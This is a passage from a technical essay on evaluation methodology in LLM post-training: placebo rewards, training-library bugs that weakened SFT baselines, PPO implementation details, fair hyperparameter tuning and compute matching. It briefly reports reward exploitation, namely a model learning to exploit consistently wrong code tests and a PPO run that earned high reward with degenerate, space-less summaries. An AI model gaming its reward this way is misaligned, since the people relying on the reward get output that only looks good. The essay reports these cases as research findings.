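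| Model and test | Strong before training? | Before | Random reward | Wrong labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 (contaminated) | Yes | 40.8% | 57.5% | 57.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | Yes | 27.2% | 53.6% | 60.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama, Operation | Yes | 60.4% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | No | 1.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama, SynLogic | No | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 21.0% |

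Placebo rewards helped both models on Operation, so they can work without contamination and on a Llama model. Contamination may still have added to the effect on MATH-500. True rewards did best on every test and were the only ones that helped much on SynLogic.

Other surprising findings followed the same pattern. Training Qwen on a single selected maths problem raised its MATH-500 score to 65.2%, not far below the 71.0% from the full dataset. Two randomly chosen problems, each used alone, gave 58.7% and 63.0%, so careful selection made only a modest difference. On SynLogic, training on one logic problem left the model at 0.8%, compared with 42.6% for the full dataset. Learning only from wrong answers nearly matched the full method on MATH-500, at 68.7%, but left the SynLogic score at 1.5%.

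The rule has exceptions. Qwen gained 8.7 points on SynLogic from random rewards despite being weak there. Both models were strong on Counterfactual, another part of KOR-Bench, but wrong labels lowered their scores. The study also tested only two models, one base and one instruct, so differences between them could come from the model family or from earlier post-training.

Still, most of the evidence fits the idea that placebos bring out what a model can already do. This idea is also compatible with the other explanations, since a biased algorithm may reinforce a useful habit or a memorized answer that the model already has. We don't know how much each of these factors contributes to the original 21-point gain. Chen and colleagues' results also show that we can't yet reliably predict which models will benefit.

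### Other placebos

Before the debate about Qwen, Singhal and colleagues (2023) used a placebo in preference training. They replaced the learned reward model with a reward for length alone and reproduced much of the usual improvement. Length is a poor measure of an answer's quality, but judges often prefer longer answers. A method meant to learn human preferences should therefore beat a reward for length, or at least produce better answers of the same length.

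A placebo can also test methods that don't change the model's weights. *TR-ICRL* (2026) puts messages about rewards into the prompt so that the model can revise its answers. Qwen2.5-7B did worse with misleading messages than with real ones, but still better than without the method. The paper suggests that when the model has answered a hard question wrongly, even an uninformative message that it is wrong can make it reconsider. Part of the gain therefore comes from asking the model to try again, and the rest from the reward.

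Training with a placebo reward can make a model worse, so the real method needs to be compared with its starting checkpoint as well as with the placebo. In Chaudhry's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11.8 points higher on MATH-500 with true rewards than with coin-flip rewards, but only 6.1 points higher than before training, because the coin-flip rewards had lowered its score.

### Running these checks

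A paper that credits its gains to a new reward should include at least one placebo run, with the same prompts, steps and hyperparameters. The right placebo depends on the claim. A format reward is a good choice for maths, because it shows how much the model gains from learning to present its answers. A random reward tests for bias in the algorithm, but it needs several seeds. The ICML 2026 summary of *Spurious Rewards* now recommends such runs as diagnostic controls.

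A placebo run takes about as much compute as the real one, so a small group may have to do it on a smaller model. A placebo run also won't reveal every problem with a reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that the tests used to check code often accept the same wrong programs every time. A model can learn to exploit consistent mistakes, but not random ones. Zhang's preregistered experiment therefore changes only the reward and keeps the programming tasks, seeds and compute the same.

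The second model should come from a different family. Two sizes of Qwen are not enough, since Shao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually responded similarly to the rewards. Qwen is a good place to start because its models are open and strong at maths. A method that works only on Qwen may still be useful to people who use it, but the paper should limit its claim to Qwen.

The evaluation should include problems written after the model's training cutoff, or new ones generated by a program. A program can produce many problems, but they should resemble the task in the paper's claim, or a failure on them will be hard to interpret. New contest problems are closer to the usual benchmarks, but there are few of them, and they are no longer unseen once developers train the next models on them.

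## Was the competing method implemented correctly?

Even if a baseline is suitable, starts from the right checkpoint and is tested fairly, a new method may beat it only because the baseline's training code has a bug. In 2026, researchers traced the results of several papers on combining SFT with reinforcement learning to such bugs.

The standard way to combine them is to run SFT on expert solutions first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Mixed methods do both in a single stage. Five of them feature in this case:

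- LUFFY trains on seven of the model's own answers to each problem and one expert solution;
- ReLIFT collects problems that the model never solves and runs SFT on expert solutions to them;
- HPT uses SFT on a problem when all the model's answers are wrong, and reinforcement learning otherwise;
- SRFT adds the two losses together at every step;
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.

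Papers on mixed methods reported improvements over the standard sequence. In April 2026, Alexis Limozin and colleagues traced those improvements to SFT baselines weakened mostly by two bugs in widely used training software. Limozin also wrote DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, which corrects the more damaging bug.

### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

A training batch is often too large for a GPU's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches. It computes a gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) for each one, adds the gradients up and updates the model once. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as processing the whole batch together.

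DeepSpeed, an open-source library for training large models, can save GPU memory by moving the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, to the CPU. It then has to send the gradients from every micro-batch to the CPU, but a bug made it send only those from the first.

Suppose a batch of 64 examples is split into eight micro-batches of eight, but a bug makes the update use only eight of the 64 examples. The GPU still processes all 64, so the run takes as long as a correct one, and it doesn't crash.

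The bug came from an attempt to fix another. With four micro-batches per update, DeepSpeed counted them from 1 to 4 the first time and from 0 to 3 afterwards. DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* changed the counting, but the new code dropped every gradient after the first. Someone pointed this out in a comment on the change, but the bug was still in the version that Limozin and colleagues examined. A related fault remained even after their correction. When an update was split up in a different way, the library kept only the last gradient, as DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes.

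Several popular post-training frameworks, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, can run on DeepSpeed. A run in one of these frameworks had the main bug only if it used an affected version, moved the optimizer to the CPU and split its batches. Many papers don't report these settings, so it is hard to tell how many other results the bug affected.

### An average of averages

The other bug was in OpenRLHF, which divides each batch among several GPUs. SFT should add up the loss on every token in the batch and divide by the total number of tokens. OpenRLHF instead calculated an average on each GPU and then averaged those averages. If two parts of a batch have total losses $S_1$ and $S_2$ and contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens, the correct and faulty losses are

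$$L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{S_1 + S_2}{n_1 + n_2} \qquad L_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{n_1} + \frac{S_2}{n_2}\right)$$

NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* illustrates the same problem with parts of 10 and 6 tokens. If the average loss per token is 1 in the first part and 2 in the second, the correct loss is (10 + 12)/16, or 1.375, and the faulty loss is 1.5. The faulty calculation gives each token in the shorter part a weight of 1/12 and each token in the longer part a weight of 1/20, when every token should get 1/16.

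The distortion is larger when the lengths differ more. With 9,000 tokens on one GPU and 1,000 on another, each token on the second counts nine times as much as each token on the first. An answer's weight therefore depends on which other answers happen to be on the same GPU. This is different from giving every answer equal weight regardless of its length, which might be a reasonable choice.

Developers had known about this kind of error for years. *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024) reports that someone first noticed it in gradient accumulation in 2021 and that another developer rediscovered it in October 2024. Hugging Face announced a fix to its widely used training code within about a day, in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), but OpenRLHF still had its version of the error in 2026.

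The error is easy to miss because it can either raise or lower the loss. Daniel and Michael Han argue that the faulty loss is always higher, but their proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length. If the losses in the example are swapped, so that the longer part averages 2 and the shorter part averages 1, the correct loss is 1.625 and the faulty loss is lower, again at 1.5.

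### The corrected comparison

SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in OpenRLHF averaged 48.3% on maths benchmarks with both bugs present and 54.0% with both fixed. The optimizer bug accounted for most of the difference. For the main comparison, Limozin and colleagues used verl, a separately written framework without these bugs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six maths tests | Llama-3.1-8B, five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
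| SFT only | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| Best mixed method | 53.2% (SRFT) | 21.5% (HPT) |

On Llama, SFT alone beat every mixed method by at least 12 points. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning has little to reward when a model rarely solves a problem. The LUFFY and ReLIFT runs on Llama never earned more than 30% of the possible training reward in 500 steps, while reinforcement learning after SFT started at about 60%.

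The bugs weakened only the baselines. SFT is a standard procedure, so researchers ran it in a general-purpose framework that had the bugs, while the mixed methods needed specialised code that didn't. The bugs also weakened the baseline of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, because its second stage started from the damaged SFT model.

Authors are also more likely to notice a problem in their own method than in a baseline. If their method scores five points lower than expected, they will probably look for a bug. They are less likely to look for one when the baseline scores five points lower than expected, because that makes their own method look successful.

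Reusing earlier baselines then spread the error.

| Paper's method | Source of its SFT baseline | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Own run in OpenRLHF | Both bugs |
| Prefix-RFT | Copied from LUFFY | Both bugs |
| ReLIFT | Own run in Llama-Factory, exact settings unpublished | Probably the optimizer bug |
| HPT | Follows earlier papers, with few details | Unclear, possibly the same bugs |
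| SRFT | Own run | Learning rate a tenth of the other papers' |

So the five papers did not provide five independent confirmations that mixed methods beat SFT. SRFT's baseline was weak because of its low learning rate, a tuning problem that fixing both bugs would not correct.

A low learning rate may also have held back SRFT. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026), a paper on another mixed method, suggests this as a possible explanation for the performance of SRFT's official checkpoint. Better tuning might therefore raise the scores of both SRFT and its baseline.

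### How much of the case against mixed methods holds up

The evidence that the bugs lowered SFT scores is strong, because the same run improved when the code was corrected, and DeepSpeed's gradients then matched those from two reference implementations. The ranking of the methods is less certain. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one seed each, and took the other three methods' scores from the original papers. On Llama, those three papers had used a different chat template. The template is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap there, but the 3.8-point lead on Qwen is less secure.

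SRFT also remained ahead on three tests outside mathematics, averaging 62.5% against 59.9% for the corrected sequence. The sequence's best result came from the full run with 500 steps of reinforcement learning, which used roughly twice as much compute as LUFFY by the critics' own estimate. A version with only 50 steps used about half as much compute as LUFFY and still averaged 55.6% on the maths tests.

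The bugs don't affect every claim in the criticised papers. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, which introduced LUFFY, reports an average gain of more than 6.4 points on six maths benchmarks over earlier RLVR methods, and those methods don't depend on the faulty SFT runs. The corrected results do undermine the further claim that a mixed method can replace a separate SFT stage.

Mixed training might also have benefits that these tests don't measure. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, running SFT and reinforcement learning in parallel preserved a model's abilities outside mathematics about as well as reinforcement learning alone, while every recipe based on SFT lowered them by 5 to 8 percentage points. The parallel version improved pass@k but was less accurate on a single attempt than the separate methods. Limozin and colleagues themselves point out that a mixed stage might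 help after a properly trained SFT stage, a combination none of the five papers tested.

SFT followed by reinforcement learning is not always the best sequence, either. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites the corrected comparison as evidence for this sequence, but also cites work on vision-language models in which reinforcement learning alone sometimes did better.

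### The details that changed PPO's result

PPO had a similar problem two years earlier. By 2024, DPO was producing many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while PPO had a reputation for being difficult and often disappointing. Even the DPO paper had used best-of-128 in place of PPO for one task.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested whether better implementation would change the comparison. They started with an ordinary version of PPO and added three techniques one after another:

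- Advantage normalization rescales PPO's estimates of how much better or worse each choice was than expected, so that they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one within a batch. This keeps the size of the updates steadier.
- A larger batch makes each update less noisy.
- A moving reference model replaces the fixed model that the KL penalty pulls towards. The reference slowly follows the model in training, so the penalty doesn't tie the model so closely to its starting point.

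They tested each version on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, and on dialogue. The programming figures are pass@5 for a 34-billion-parameter model. The dialogue figures are scores from a reward model that was not used in training.

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Ordinary PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
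| + advantage normalization | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + larger batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 0.678 |

On the introductory problems, ordinary PPO scored 16.2 points below iterative DPO (which creates new preference pairs from the model's own answers), while the final version of PPO scored 10.2 points above it. A paper that used ordinary PPO as its baseline would have reported the opposite ranking.

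The same details hardly mattered for dialogue, where ordinary PPO already did nearly as well as the final version. An implementation that does well on an easy task may therefore not be good enough for a harder one.

Each row of the table also includes the techniques above it, so the table doesn't measure each technique's importance separately. Xu and colleagues say that the larger batch brought the greatest benefit, but on APPS the biggest improvement came from advantage normalization. Adding the techniques in a different order could have given different increments.

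The comparison may also have been unfair to DPO. On CodeContests, another programming benchmark, the DPO model solved no problems and often produced meaningless code. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a weakness of DPO, but since training started from a working SFT model, the zero score could also mean that the training setup was unsuitable. On a safety task, better data preparation greatly improved DPO's results. At first, 55.4% of its answers were safe. Extra SFT on safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%. With repeated rounds of newly generated answers, it reached 99.9%, compared with 99.5% for PPO, although PPO's answers were still more helpful.

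### Small choices in a reproduction

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) list more than 20 choices they made while reproducing OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. Some are easy to get wrong without noticing.

One implementation error involves the marker that tells a model to stop. Training software pads short texts to make every text in a batch the same length, and ignores the padding when calculating the loss. Many programs use the end-of-text marker as padding, so the software also ignores the real end marker, and the model may never learn to stop. This can damage an SFT baseline too, especially if the judge or the answer extractor penalizes rambling.

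Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, can also cause problems for PPO. PPO compares an answer's probability before and after an update. With dropout on, the two probabilities differ even before the model has been updated, so PPO starts from a false signal. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off to avoid this.

They also initialized PPO's value model, which predicts the reward of an unfinished answer, from the trained reward model. The reward model had been trained to score answers only at the end marker, so they gave a fixed reward of −1 to any answer without one.

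GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the reproduction's best 6.9-billion-parameter model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The reproduction's 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. They might have won partly because they were larger, so this doesn't prove that the reproduction matches the original exactly.

Huang and colleagues also did not test most of the choices separately, so their list is more useful as a guide to implementing PPO than as a ranking of which details matter. They did test reward whitening, which rescales the rewards within a batch. Whitening made the summaries shorter and led the judge to prefer them less often. Among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening performed about the same, so whitening seems to have affected the win rate mainly through length.

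Even a good implementation of PPO sometimes failed. Two of the runs with a 1-billion-parameter model moved very far from the SFT model and earned high rewards, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One of these models had learned to join words without spaces. Researchers who ran PPO only once could have mistaken such a run for the method's normal performance.

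### Checking a baseline before relying on it

Before comparing a new method with an established one, researchers should try to reproduce the established method's published score with the original model, data and test. If they can't, their implementation may be faulty, or the original paper may have left something out. Until they find the cause, beating their version is weak evidence that the new method is better. They should also investigate if a competing method scores well below the checkpoint it started from, as ordinary PPO did on APPS.

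Matching a published score doesn't show that an implementation is correct if the published score came from faulty code. Anyone who installed the same versions of OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed could have reproduced the low SFT score. Only a comparison with verl showed that something was wrong. The two codebases have to be independent in the parts that affect the score, because TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory have different developers but can all run the same DeepSpeed optimizer.

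A small test can find some bugs without a full second run. Daniel and Michael Han trained the same model with a batch of 16 and with 16 micro-batches of one, then compared the weights, which should have been almost identical. For the later bug, DeepSpeed's developers used a tiny three-layer network. Before the fix, its weights differed from those of a reference run by up to 0.002, twice the learning rate. After the fix, the largest difference was less than a hundred-millionth.

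Running every method in one codebase reduces the risk that a bug affects only one side. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* does this, using code derived from ReLIFT's. But reimplementing several competing methods creates new chances for mistakes. Training repeatedly collapsed with the version of SRFT included in HPT's code, and reporting the collapsed run as SRFT's result would have made the paper's own method look much better than it was. The paper also modified HPT to use SFT alone on the expert solutions, because with only 128 of them available, this worked better than HPT's usual mixture.

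Copying scores avoids these mistakes and saves compute. It can even favor a competing method if the score comes from the paper that introduced it, since its inventors wanted it to work well. There is no such assurance when the score comes from a rival's paper. Prefix-RFT took its SFT score from LUFFY, where the researchers were trying to beat SFT and had less reason to investigate why its score was low.

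A results table should mark each score as copied or re-run. For a copied score, readers need to know which paper it came from and whether that paper used the same evaluation. For a re-run, they need the software versions, the main settings and the score that the original paper reported. If someone later finds a bug in the software, the version numbers let readers work out which results it could have affected.

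## What does it mean to treat competing methods equally?

A baseline can run on correct code from the right starting checkpoint and still lose because its learning rate was wrong or its rival trained for longer. Researchers use four different standards to rule this out:

- identical settings: every method runs with the same learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters;
- equal tuning: every method gets the same number of attempts at finding good hyperparameters, and the researchers report its best result;
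- published recipes: every method runs with the settings its developers recommend;
- equal cost: every method gets the same amount of some resource, such as data or GPU time.

These standards can produce different winners. The table gives invented scores for two methods at three learning rates.

| Learning rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 55 |
| Medium | 58 | 62 |
| High | 51 | 64 |

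Suppose A's developers recommend the low rate, B's developers recommend the medium one, and a run of B takes three times as much compute. If both methods use the low rate, A wins 60 to 55. If each gets three attempts, B wins 64 to 60. If both use their published recipes, B wins 62 to 60. If both get the same compute, A can train for three times as long, and if that raises its score to 65, A wins again.

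The right standard of equal treatment depends on the claim. Someone who wants a method that works without tuning needs a comparison of published recipes, while a developer who plans to tune their chosen method needs a comparison of equally tuned methods. Claims about efficiency require comparisons at equal resource use. Identical settings are appropriate when a control run differs from the new method in one component, provided each setting means the same thing in both runs.

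### When the same number means different things

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed DPO in a way that makes shared settings misleading. Their loss drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability of an answer's tokens instead of the sum, and asks the better answer to win by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta - \gamma)\big], \qquad \Delta = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{|y_l|}$$

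Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two averages. DPO also has a parameter called $\beta$, but there it multiplies a sum over all the tokens. Suppose both answers to a prompt have 200 tokens, and training raises the better answer's average log-probability by 0.05 per token relative to the worse one's. With $\beta = 0.1$, this changes the quantity inside DPO's $\sigma$ by 0.1 × 200 × 0.05, or 1. With the same $\beta$, it changes the quantity inside SimPO's $\sigma$ by 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. SimPO would need a $\beta$ of 20 to match DPO's change.

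The margin makes a low $\beta$ even more of a problem, because the better answer clears it only when its average log-probability exceeds the worse answer's by $\gamma/\beta$. The next table compares a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 with the values Meng and colleagues used for their own models. The last column converts that gap into a ratio of typical token probabilities.

| Settings | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Gap needed, $\gamma/\beta$ | Probability ratio per token |
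|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's usual $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 148 |
| SimPO, Mistral base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| SimPO, Mistral instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| SimPO, Llama 3 base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| SimPO, Llama 3 instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

A gap of 5 is practically unattainable. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so the worse answer's typical token would need a probability below 0.7%, which is more typical of gibberish than of a slightly worse answer.

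As a result, training gives nearly the same weight to pairs the model already separates well and pairs it doesn't. The loss weights each pair by $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the weight is 0.62 for a pair with no gap and 0.60 for a pair with a gap of 1. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, it falls from 0.73 to 0.27, so training concentrates on the pairs with smaller gaps. The low $\beta$ also shrinks all the gradients, but optimizers such as AdamW largely correct for that by rescaling them.

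Li used these values, 0.1 and 0.5, in a large comparison of preference methods. SimPO finished 11.5 points behind DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Li says that each variant ran with its published default settings, but Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5, at least 20 times the value Li used. The result is therefore weak evidence against SimPO with its recommended settings. The settings may not fully explain the gap, because SimPO came first with the same values on a 7-billion-parameter model.

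Even the learning rate, which has the same definition for every method, may need a different value for each. Meng and colleagues found that the best rate depended on the method and that the choice of rate strongly affected the scores. For SimPO alone, their chosen rates ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ across four starting models.

### Why more attempts produce a higher score

Suppose a researcher runs a method $n$ times, every setting is equally good, and the scores differ only through normally distributed noise. The best score will still be above average. The chance that all $n$ scores fall below a given value is the chance for one score raised to the power $n$, which gives an expected best of

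$$\mu + \sigma_{\text{run}} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\, \Phi(z)^{n-1} \phi(z)\, dz$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The integral is 0 for one run, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for 20.

In Li's experiments, five DPO runs with different seeds had scores with a standard deviation of 2.27 points. With that much noise, the best of 20 runs would, on average, beat a single run of an equally good method by 4.2 points and the best of five runs of that method by 1.6 points. Repeating the chosen setting with new seeds removes the part of this advantage that comes from lucky training runs. Researchers should pick the setting, like the temperature, on questions outside the final test.

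Meng and colleagues suggest that earlier papers underestimated the importance of tuning and may have reported weak baselines as a result. They tuned every method, but the number of settings they searched differed. Their ranges allow 48 combinations for SimPO (two values of $\beta$, six of $\gamma$ and four learning rates) and 12 for DPO (three values of $\beta$ and four learning rates). If they tried every combination and all were equally good, SimPO's best score would be higher than DPO's by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, purely by chance.

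That is probably too little to explain SimPO's lead over DPO, which ranged from 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. This test has 805 prompts and a machine judge. Noise between runs would need a standard deviation above 6 points to produce even the smallest of these leads. SimPO also beat R-DPO, a variant of DPO with 48 possible combinations of its own, by 3.6 to 4.8 points.

Giving each method the same number of tuning attempts isn't always fair either. A method with three sensitive hyperparameters needs more attempts than a method with one, and a search helps only if its range includes good settings. SimPO's search stopped at a $\beta$ of 2.5, although Meng and colleagues note that a value as high as 10 worked better in some setups. Researchers also tend to know where to search for their own method, because they tried many settings while developing it.

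Two studies from 2018 found this problem in other areas of machine learning. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom tuned several language model architectures with the same automatic procedure and found that a standard, older design outperformed newer ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic and colleagues compared variants of generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a network that learns to detect its fakes. Most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts.

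### Showing the whole tuning curve

Dodge and colleagues proposed a way to report tuning in *Show Your Work* (2019). Instead of a method's best score alone, researchers report the best score they would expect after any given number of attempts. They need only the scores from the runs they have already made. If $m$ runs produced the scores $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_m$, the expected best of $n$ attempts is

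$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{m}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{m}\right)^n\right]$$

The term in brackets is the chance that $v_i$ is the highest of $n$ scores drawn at random from the list, with repeats allowed. The table applies the formula to two invented methods with five runs each.

| Attempts | Method C (50, 52, 54, 56, 60) | Method D (55, 56, 56, 57, 57) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
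| 2 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| 3 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 56.9 |

A paper that reported only the best runs would rank C above D, 60 to 57. But the curve shows that D is the better choice for anyone who can do only one or two runs.

The curve can't rise above the best score in the list, so it becomes unreliable as $n$ approaches the number of runs. Bhat (2026) ran into this limit in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The method, PLVR, searches for a program that combines fixed routines with small fine-tuned models, without changing a language model's weights. Bhat compared this guided search with drawing programs at random. The guided search's expected best score was 40.2 points higher after five draws but only 7.6 points higher after 60. There were only 64 random programs, so by 60 draws the random search's curve had almost reached their maximum and couldn't show what further random draws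 would find.

Bhat therefore relies more on the medians, 65.6% for guided programs and 17.5% for random ones. Unequal tuning may bias this comparison. The guided search scored about 14,400 candidates and kept 213, so its median describes programs that had already been filtered by score, while the random programs apparently had not. A fairer control would score the same number of random programs and keep a similar share of the best.

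### Using published recipes

Running each method as its developers recommend saves a great deal of compute. Li defends using defaults by arguing that most practitioners do the same and that tuning 20 variants separately would take too many runs. Following the developers' recipe can also preserve choices that a shared setup would remove. For example, Meng and colleagues trained every method with Adam, although the developers of KTO, one of the baselines, had used a different optimizer.

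Developers choose their recipes for particular models and data, so a recipe may not transfer. ORPO can train directly on a base model, but Meng and colleagues departed from its published procedure and got better results by starting it from the same SFT model as the other methods. A sensible compromise is to give each method an equal search that includes its published recipe, so that the baseline does at least as well as its developers' defaults on the questions used for tuning.

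Instead of re-running published recipes, Bhat used the published models themselves as PLVR's reinforcement learning baselines. Nobody could then suspect Bhat of undertraining the baselines, but Bhat also had no control over their data, size or starting checkpoint.

### Matching data, model size and teacher

No published model was similar to PLVR in both data and size, so Bhat made two kinds of comparison. PLVR used roughly 19,000 synthetic training examples, and its fine-tuned models have about 57 billion parameters in total, not counting the language model they assist. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and average accuracy on three customer-service domains of τ²-Bench, which tests the use of software tools.

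| System | Matched to PLVR on | Main difference | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-14B | Data | Much smaller | 55.0% | – |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | Data | Smaller | – | 56.4% |
| INTELLECT-3 106B | Parameters | About 100 times as much data | 57.6% | 47.3% |
| PLVR with Gemma 12B | – | – | 83.8% | 57.3% |
| PLVR with Muse Glimmer 30B | – | – | 85.0% | 79.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B alone | – | – | 67.9% | 59.3% |

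The two kinds of comparison address different objections. A win over only the data-matched models might have been due to PLVR's larger size, while a win over only INTELLECT-3 would not have shown how PLVR compares with reinforcement learning on a similar amount of data. On coding, PLVR wins both comparisons by a wide margin. On tool use, its lead over Nemotron-Cascade-2 with the smaller language model is under one point.

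Neither comparison starts all the methods from the same checkpoint. In Bhat's headline result, PLVR with Muse Glimmer led the three models by an average of 27.8 points, but Muse Glimmer alone was already about 9 points ahead of them. Nemotron 3 Nano is the closest to a shared starting point, since Nemotron-Cascade-2 comes from the same base model. With Nemotron 3 Nano, PLVR led by 10 points on one tool-use domain and 5 on another, with no result for the third. These leads are better evidence about the method, though they come from a single company preprint with three runs per system.

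When one method learns from another model's answers, the strength of that teacher also needs matching. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on 40,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The SFT runs learned from a larger model's solutions, whereas the reinforcement learning runs had only a reward for their own answers.

The same teacher may not help two models equally. After SFT on a Qwen teacher's solutions, Qwen3-14B improved on some knowledge and planning tests, but Gemma-3-12B got worse on every test outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher's solutions being closer to what the Qwen student would write. That is plausible, but the students also differed in other ways. For example, only the Gemma model had already been post-trained. A third run with a Gemma teacher would test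 the explanation.

### Counting the compute

Cheng and colleagues' setup also shows how hard it is to match SFT and reinforcement learning on cost. Researchers often measure compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. A common approximation is two FLOPs per parameter for each token a model reads or generates, and six for each token it trains on, because training also runs backwards through the network. (This leaves out some costs that grow with the length of the text.)

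The SFT run made 1.5 passes over 40,000 solutions. The reinforcement learning run took 200 steps, each with 512 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. If we assume that every answer has 2,000 tokens, the runs require the following compute for a 14-billion-parameter model.

| | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers processed | 60,000 | 1,638,400 |
| Tokens | 120 million | 3.28 billion |
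| Generating answers (2 × 14 billion per token) | – | 0.92 × 10²⁰ |
| Training on them (6 × 14 billion per token) | 0.10 × 10²⁰ | 2.75 × 10²⁰ |
| Total FLOPs | 0.10 × 10²⁰ | 3.67 × 10²⁰ |

Reinforcement learning uses about 36 times as much compute as SFT, and more if the algorithm also has to run a reference model. However, the SFT total leaves out the teacher's compute. Generating 40,000 correct solutions with a 32-billion-parameter teacher adds 0.05 × 10²⁰ FLOPs if every attempt is correct, or 0.20 × 10²⁰ if only one in four is. The ratio then falls to 24 in the first case and 12 in the second. Including the teacher's own training would raise the SFT total enormously, but it is odd to count that compute if the teacher is free to download.

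To match the compute, leaving out the teacher's, SFT would need about 55 passes over its 40,000 solutions, or about 1.5 million different solutions at the same 1.5 passes each. A paper can't hold both data and compute fixed here, so ideally it would report one run with matched data and one with matched compute.

GPU-hours are closer than FLOPs to what researchers pay for, but they also depend on the software. A model generates answers one token at a time, which often leaves much of a GPU's capacity unused, so generation can take a larger share of the hours than of the FLOPs. In Li's comparison, online reinforcement learning beat SFT by 3.6 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but took about six times as long.

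Searching for good settings also uses compute. SimPO took about 20% less time per run than an ordinary implementation of DPO, so 15 SimPO runs would take about as long as 12 DPO runs. Trying all 48 combinations in SimPO's search would take about as long as 38 DPO runs.

Bhat decided against matching FLOPs, arguing that a wrong figure would be worse than none when the baselines come from other groups and PLVR combines several fine-tuned models with a program search. Reporting resource use separately is reasonable in that case. But PLVR's claimed advantage "at matched budget" then refers to data or parameters, and readers can't tell whether it would hold at equal compute.

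### When the ranking depends on the budget

Equal compute may still give a misleading answer if the amount is small. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They fitted each method's progress with a curve that levels off:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

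$R(C)$ is the share of correct answers after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises.

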